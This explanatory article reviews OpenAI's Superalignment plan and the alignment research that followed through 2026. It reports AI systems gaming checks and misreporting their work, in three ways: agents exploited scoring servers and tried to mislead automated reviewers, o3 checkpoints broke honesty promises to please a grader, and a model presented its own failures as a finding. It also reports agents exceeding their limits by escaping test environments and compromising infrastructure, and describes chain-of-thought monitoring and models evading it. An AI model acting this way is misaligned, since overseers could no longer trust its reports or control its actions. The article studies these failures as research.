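OpenAI became more interested in the related question of whether people or other models can detect bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought. Kirchner and colleagues rewarded the model for solutions that a verifier rated as convincing, but monitoring a chain of thought calls for nearly the opposite training method. OpenAI tries not to reward or punish anything in the chain of thought, because a model rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning may learn to hide its bad intentions.

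**Interpretability** research continued at both OpenAI and Anthropic, although Anthropic already had its own program. At OpenAI, Dupré la Tour used sparse autoencoders to study models that had become misaligned, and Gao moved on to training small models whose mechanisms people could trace.

When researchers stayed at OpenAI, their lines of research mostly stayed too. Weak-to-strong generalization lost the most people and continued elsewhere. It was the easiest line to move to another institution because OpenAI had published the code and the experiments need no secret data or enormous model.

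### Who runs alignment at OpenAI?

When OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, it said it would absorb the work into its other research, according to Gizmodo (2024). Gizmodo also reported that Schulman took charge of research on the risks of more powerful models. He held that job for less than three months. Jakub Pachocki replaced Sutskever as chief scientist, according to the forum post *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

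In September 2024, Altman announced a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam. OpenAI had created it to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit all of humanity, and despite its name, it was not a successor to Superalignment. A spokesperson later described it as a support function that explained the mission to employees and the public, according to dev.ua. OpenAI disbanded the team in early 2026 and moved its seven employees to other teams, Platformer reported in *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Achiam became the company's "chief futurist" and announced his departure that July.

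The technical work continued in two other groups, Alignment and Safety Systems. In *Announcing: OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, a researcher who joined the Alignment team in January 2025 writes that she found more safety research there than she expected, but that much of it was too short or informal for OpenAI's main website. OpenAI started the blog in December 2025 to publish such work. *Hello World*, its first post, compares the blog to a lab notebook and says that many teams share responsibility for alignment.

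Safety Systems worked more directly on the models OpenAI was releasing. Johannes Heidecke led it from 2024, and his responsibilities included alignment and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

In July 2026, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. Heidecke left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. In a memo quoted by *WIRED*, chief research officer Mark Chen said that OpenAI was training models much faster and had less time between releases, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen told *WIRED* that safety researchers would now have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and products.

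This argument is reasonable, since a safety team that sees a model only at the end of development can do little except delay it. The drawback is that the person responsible for safety also has a research role in the organization that builds the models. Stan counted this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put safety under a research leader. The problem existed before the July change, since Leike's team had also depended on research managers for its computing power.

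The reorganization continued into August. OpenAI's head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, had left in July. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also cites a *WIRED* report of a "messy reorganization" of the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models. The reorganization came just as OpenAI learned that those models had escaped their test environments and hacked other organizations' systems.

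The *Financial Times* reported that in July OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assesses whether models could cause catastrophic harm. OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). The team works on dangerous capabilities, so disbanding it would not mean that OpenAI had stopped doing alignment research.

### Measuring whether a model works for its grader

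OpenAI's most relevant alignment study of 2026 was *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a joint project with Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behavior. In 2022, OpenAI had warned that models might learn to tell evaluators what they wanted to hear. The study examines a modern form of this problem, in which the evaluator is a grader, an automated process that scores a model's outputs.

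A model that does what its developers intend and a model that does whatever its grader rewards will behave identically as long as the two agree. Critics of the 2022 plan had made a similar point about good behavior in training. Højmark and colleagues got around this by changing what the model believed about its grader:

1. They wrote two collections of artificial documents. In one, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders want honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
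2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each collection.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared what they did.

If the copies' behavior differs in line with the grader's supposed preferences, the model gives more weight to the grader than to OpenAI's leaders, at least on that task. The researchers could have stated the preferences in the prompt, but the model might have treated them as false or treated the prompt as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 did treat such a prompt as a test and chose the code style that users preferred.

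They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor it would be honest and could finish the work only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%, which widened the difference from 16 percentage points to 78.

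The result was less dramatic across 14 coding tests, where the models' preference for the grader over users and developers rose on average during training, but by amounts that varied from test to test. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and OpenAI's leaders, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it more likely that training increased the models' attention to graders in particular, rather than their sensitivity to the documents in general.

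The percentages suggest what this kind of training can do when nothing counteracts it. They do not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released, because the run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. The researchers also compared OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b with a version that other people had trained to cheat for reward. The average shift toward the grader's preferences was 33 percentage points in the original model and 86 in the version trained to cheat, which is good evidence that the method detects what it is meant to.

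Højmark and colleagues doubted that more varied training alone would fix the problem, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader rewards will get full marks in the new situations too. They also cited the prover-verifier paper on the risk that a model with a flawed grader will pursue answers that look correct rather than ones that are. The study comes closer to the stress tests promised in 2023 than most of what the Superalignment team published, though it measures a tendency and does not test a complete set of safeguards.

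Two other recent OpenAI projects are useful for products that people already use, but don't deal directly with work that people cannot judge. In one, OpenAI trained models to prioritize instructions from trusted sources, which makes it harder for an attacker to take control of a model by hiding commands in a web page. The other, LASER, described in a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the data most worth using in a safety evaluation.

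### How much of the 2022 plan is left?

Pachocki gave the fullest recent account of OpenAI's approach in September 2026. All three pillars of the 2022 plan are still recognizable in it, but people play a smaller part in the first two.

The first pillar was training on human feedback. Pachocki (2026) writes in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI and other developers now reward a model for acting consistently with a written set of principles, usually as judged by another AI. He considers this very effective in ordinary cases but brittle in unfamiliar ones. For example, during an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people but did other things outside their task and against the spirit of their training.

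Developers also try to make good behavior generalize from a model's pretraining, for instance by adding texts that encourage it. Pachocki objects that a model under strong pressure to achieve difficult goals can learn to twist its well-meaning reasoning to justify what it was going to do anyway. He calls generalization the fundamental challenge of alignment. The Superalignment team had also put generalization near the center of its work, but it mostly studied whether a model could learn a task from flawed labels, while Pachocki is asking whether a model's values will hold up in situations that nobody trained it for.

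The second pillar was AI assistance for human evaluators. The Codex reviewer continues this work, but Pachocki describes chain-of-thought monitoring as OpenAI's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. OpenAI could not have planned on this in 2022, because its first encouraging results with reasoning models came in mid-2023. The idea is that if training rewards only the outcome, the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of its first reasoning model, o1-preview, from users partly to avoid later pressure to make it presentable.

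OpenAI's rule against supervising the reasoning also preserves one of Leike's principles, that validation should stay separate from training.

Chain-of-thought monitoring is becoming less dependable, however. In spring 2026, OpenAI reported that reasoning models struggled to control their own chains of thought, which helps monitoring. By September, Pachocki wrote that OpenAI could rely on monitoring less and less. Models now mix reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing any reasoning down. OpenAI hopes to compensate by combining monitoring with interpretability, using both the written reasoning and information from inside the network.

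The goal of the third pillar, automated alignment research, has changed less than those of the other two, but its context has changed more. Pachocki lists building an automated AI researcher, and working with it on alignment, first among OpenAI's priorities. In 2022, Leike could still describe a fairly narrow system that would mainly help with safety. Pachocki expects the same automation to drive recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, and says OpenAI is pursuing this because it sees no other way to stay at the frontier. Critics of Leike's plan had worried that one research assistant would speed up both alignment research and the development of the systems that need aligning.

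Pachocki shares some of their worry. He believes no company has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and he says OpenAI will hold back further scaling when necessary. In 2022, critics had asked the company to say which results would make it stop. Pachocki still does not name a threshold, but he wants governments, international bodies or outside auditors to enforce one.

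## How does the output measure up to the four-year goal?

The four years end in July 2027. With seven months left, nobody has solved the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) acknowledges that the company does not yet know how to safely reach aligned AI that fully automates its own improvement. Leike's schedule called for the automated alignment researcher to be mostly finished by mid-2026. AI agents can now do some alignment research very well, but mainly on problems that come with a score they can raise, and they sometimes cheat.

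The table includes papers that OpenAI published in the two months after it broke up the team.

| Part of the plan | Published by July 2024 | Position in December 2026 | Debt to the team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training signal | A critic that finds planted bugs; a model that writes checkable math | AI reviewers check code in products and in training | Large at OpenAI |
| Generalization | Students that beat weak supervisors, but only slightly in reward modeling | Much better methods for small models | Large |
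| Validation | Features extracted from GPT-4 | Automated audits of behavior; monitoring of written reasoning | Small |
| Stress tests | A model trained to fool a verifier with wrong solutions to grade-school math problems | Studies of single kinds of misalignment | Moderate |
| Automated researcher | Nothing close to one | Agents that run well-defined experiments and improve measurable results | Large at Anthropic |

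### Training, validation and stress tests

OpenAI wanted a training signal that would work on tasks people cannot judge unaided, and for computer code it has part of one. The best AI reviewers find most of the real bugs that human reviewers missed. But code is a favorable case, because people eventually discover many bugs by running the program, and researchers can then check the AI's reviews against those bugs. There is much less evidence that AI review works for things nobody can run, such as a research strategy.

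The team's most lasting contribution to research on generalization was probably a way to measure progress. Its own training methods had narrow uses, but other researchers could look for better methods with the same setup.

The automated search for bad behavior that the plan called for now exists, but little of it came from the team's work. One tool, Petri, holds simulated conversations with a model to try to provoke misbehavior, then scores the model's conduct. OpenAI's main check, reading the chain of thought, came from its work on reasoning models. The team's work on sparse autoencoders did help later, when OpenAI used the technique to find the "toxic persona" feature.

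Stress testing is the least developed part. Leike wanted to test a whole set of safeguards against a model trying to get past them, but OpenAI's later studies of emergent misalignment and reward-seeking did not include such a test.

### Claude agents on the weak-to-strong problem

The best evidence on automated alignment research comes from two experiments at Anthropic. Kirchner, who had worked on weak-to-strong generalization at OpenAI, coauthored both. Leike coauthored the first, in which AI agents worked on the Superalignment team's own problem.

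Wen and colleagues ran nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6, each in a separate sandbox. The agents had to find ways to train a 4-billion-parameter model on labels from a 0.5-billion-parameter model. They proposed ideas, ran experiments, and shared findings and code with each other. They had no correct labels, but they could submit predictions to a server that returned the PGR.

Two researchers reached a PGR of 0.23 on chat preferences after a week of tuning. The agents raised it to 0.97 in five days, working a combined 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 an hour.

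The comparison favors the agents in some ways. They worked several times as many hours as two people can in a week, and they could invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. They could also submit unlimited predictions, so they were partly fitting their methods to the test. Still, these advantages alone are unlikely to explain an improvement this large, and the best method also worked on tasks the agents had not been trying to improve on.

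Some of the methods were unusual, including one that Wen and colleagues called alien. It used the strong model's internal representation of each training example to select the half whose weak labels best matched the labels of similar examples, then trained only on that half. This reached a PGR of 0.75. The method resembles the theorists' idea that a student can correct a mistake when most of the neighboring examples have correct labels.

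Anthropic reported that the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on math and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline for code. The second-best method reached 0.75 on math but made code results worse, because it relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which were poor on code.

A trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system produced a gain of half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method used in this trial the agents' most effective, but the technical report identifies it as one that had scored 0.78. The researchers tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's own preferences, so a better one might work. The agents have nearly solved the problem for one pair of small models, but nobody has yet shown that the solution helps with a large one.

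The agents also needed less guidance than one might expect. They made faster progress when each began with a different vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools. Without these suggestions they soon converged on similar ideas, but still reached almost three times the human baseline. They did worse when given a fixed sequence of steps, because they had to run full experiments before trying an idea in a quick test.

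### Fixing known alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) moved from one research problem to ten kinds of bad behavior, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. For each behavior, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked for up to 48 hours. An agent would propose a training method, write a short paper about it before seeing any results, and train a small open model for about half an hour. It could not have the small model copy a stronger one.

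On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

share closed = (score after training − score before) / (1 − score before)

The researchers combined results from three to five benchmarks by taking their geometric mean, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. For example, shares of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 have a geometric mean of 0.38 and an ordinary average of 0.53. A method that leaves any one benchmark unimproved scores zero.

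The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the lowest result for sycophancy and the highest for reward hacking. All ten also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the improvements carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures the researchers chose to address, taking 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues did not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers could not test or revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer test was whether human ideas helped the agents. The agents did about as well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea as in 30 runs where they chose their own direction.

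In 2023, Leike said the first automated researcher would only have to align a slightly more capable successor, and a smaller trial came close to that. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had closed 65% of the safety gap on Petri audits with about 2,400 examples, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

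That is a striking result for so little data, but it has limits. Sonnet 5 was directly optimizing its score on these audits, which covered only the ten failures. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning. The two models were also almost equally capable, at 156 and 158 on an index of general ability, so the trial provides little evidence about a much wider gap.

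### OpenAI's research intern

In autumn 2025, OpenAI set a target of building an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*. The March 2028 target falls eight months after the Superalignment deadline, by which an automated researcher was supposed to have finished its work.

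On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern target. It defined an intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take an experienced person a few days. Fortune (2026) pointed out that the company was judging this by its own metrics.

Many of OpenAI's figures measure how much its researchers use agents, not the quality of the research. By mid-August, agents were doing 3.1 workdays' worth of work for every workday of human labor, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of computation a day. OpenAI also reported that success rates had generally risen from January to July, but people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning.

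Anthropic published a broader estimate the same month, that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). "Leads" means that Claude does most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervise. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the share had been below 1% in February and that Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how employees had carried them out, and a separate Claude model rated how automated they were.

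The growth is very fast, but 26% is far below the 99% or more that Leike wanted. If AI did that share of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 / 0.74). AI helps with most of the other work too, so the real speedup could be larger. The 26% figure covers AI research in general, so it does not show how much alignment research Claude leads.

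### Choosing what to work on

Leike told Filan that an automated alignment researcher would need to do two kinds of work. It would have to implement and run machine learning experiments, which he expected the whole industry to automate. It would also have to decide which experiments would help solve a problem like scalable oversight, and automating that was his team's job. Recent tests suggest that models have become much better at the first kind of work than at the second.

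Designing experiments for a given problem falls somewhere in between. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested this on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran all the experiments, so the comparison did not depend on how well each model could program. The best human expert needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same result (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

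By this measure, leading models have doubled their efficiency about every three months since December 2025. Their final results have been doubling only about every 14.6 months, with no recent acceleration. The test also supplies the research problem, so it doesn't measure whether a model can find one worth studying.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) addressed that question more directly. It tested models on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, comparing their choices of the better proposal with those of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' judgments 60% of the time, and most others did about as well as chance. Another researcher would match them an estimated 77% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 percentage points.

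The human figures bear on the 2022 dispute, which was partly about whether people can judge alignment research. Before the researchers discussed the proposals, their estimated agreement was 53%, where guessing would give 50%. It rose to 68% after one-on-one discussions, when Baig and colleagues kept only the judgments that people felt strongly about. The 77% applies to pairs with a large difference in scores. These figures support critics who predicted that experts would disagree about which research was promising, although they cover proposals and not finished work.

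Other tests point the same way:

- Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, had models write proposals using only literature available by 2025, then compared them with papers published in 2026. The models matched human communities on broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. The test would, however, penalize a good idea that nobody had published.
- Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents the chance to invent a training technique as good as one in a recent paper they had not seen. Their best efforts achieved 15% of that technique's gains, despite thousands of dollars' worth of computation.
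- Anthropic compared Claude's choice of next step with a researcher's at difficult points in real projects. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude matched the person's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

These results are compatible with the success of the Claude agents, because an agent can make up for mediocre judgment by trying hundreds of ideas when each experiment returns a reliable score. Anthropic said it had deliberately chosen a problem "unusually well-suited to automation" and that most alignment problems are not as neat. It hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually be used to train agents to judge work that has no clear score, which is close to the original Superalignment plan.

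### Can people trust the results?

A very capable researcher could still produce results that nobody should rely on. In 2023, Leike said the important question was whether a system doing more work than people could inspect would lie to them or try to take over. The 2026 experiments give only a little evidence on this, and some of it is discouraging.

The agents working on weak-to-strong supervision found several ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. On math, one agent ignored the weak teacher after finding that the most common answer was usually right. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some extracted correct answers from the scoring server by changing a single prediction and checking whether the score went up. Wen and colleagues had not predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block them, agents found new ones.

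People did detect these cases, and Anthropic disqualified the entries. Wen and colleagues also said that understanding and checking the agents' ideas took far less time than coming up with them would have. That supports Leike's claim that evaluation is easier than generation, at least for methods that people can still understand.

In the later experiment, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to get a higher score by chance. In eight, it tried to mislead the automated reviewer that had to approve its plan. None of these attempts became a reported result. But the agents did not try hard to hide their cheating, and some described it openly in their reasoning. Catching them is therefore a much easier test than catching a model that conceals its intentions.

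Honest mistakes can also be hard to catch. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

A follow-up in November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six newer models met the standard Epoch expects of employees. The models also preferred their own output to better human work. This is a particular problem for automated alignment research, where developers would need models to help review other models' work. A reviewer that favors machine-written work could consistently approve weak research, and more computing power would only increase the amount of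 weak research produced.

AI agents already do so much work that human review is difficult. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent activity a week for closer examination, and that about 50 of the most serious, or one in 2,000, reach a person. Human reviewers therefore depend on other AI systems to select the transcripts they read.

OpenAI had a more serious failure in the months before it announced its research intern. On July 20, it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service used for training and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Agents that are good enough to speed up research can evidently still be unsafe to leave unsupervised on the company's computers.

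### How good was the team's work?

The team lasted less than a year, but it arguably helped found a productive field of experiments. Before December 2023, most work on supervising superhuman AI consisted of theory, toy problems, or tests with people. Weak-to-strong generalization let researchers study the problem with ordinary models, and gave them published code and a single number to improve. Outside groups reproduced the effect, theorists explained when it should occur, and Anthropic later used Burns and colleagues' method as a baseline for its agents. Those agents could work on the problem largely because the team had made it measurable.

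A skeptic would answer that the team made the problem measurable by leaving out the hardest parts. Its main experiments used tasks with known answers and models that were not pursuing hidden goals. Later work has a similar limitation. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their agents have nothing to improve when a failure is new or too rare to have a benchmark. Those failures may be the most dangerous ones. Burns and colleagues presented their methods as proofs of concept, but the team published little that would reassure anyone worried mainly about a model that behaves well only while people are checking.

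Still, the plan did not get a fair test. The team existed for ten and a half months of the planned 48, and Leike's first milestone was due a year after OpenAI disbanded it. In that time the team also lost one of its two leaders and, according to Kahn's sources, was short of computing power. The agents that made the 2026 experiments possible did not exist yet, so the team probably could not have built its automated researcher by mid-2024 with any budget.

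The team probably missed the goal more for lack of time than for lack of computing power. Its methods were not ready to run at full scale when it started, and Anthropic's first experiment with automated researchers cost little. Anthropic also says that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a leading model. But one of Kahn's sources said that the shortage of computing power had held back the team's more ambitious ideas, and outsiders can't tell how much was lost without knowing what those ideas were. The shortages of time and computing power are reasons not to blame the researchers, but they don't excuse OpenAI, which chose the deadline, controlled the computing power and dissolved the team.
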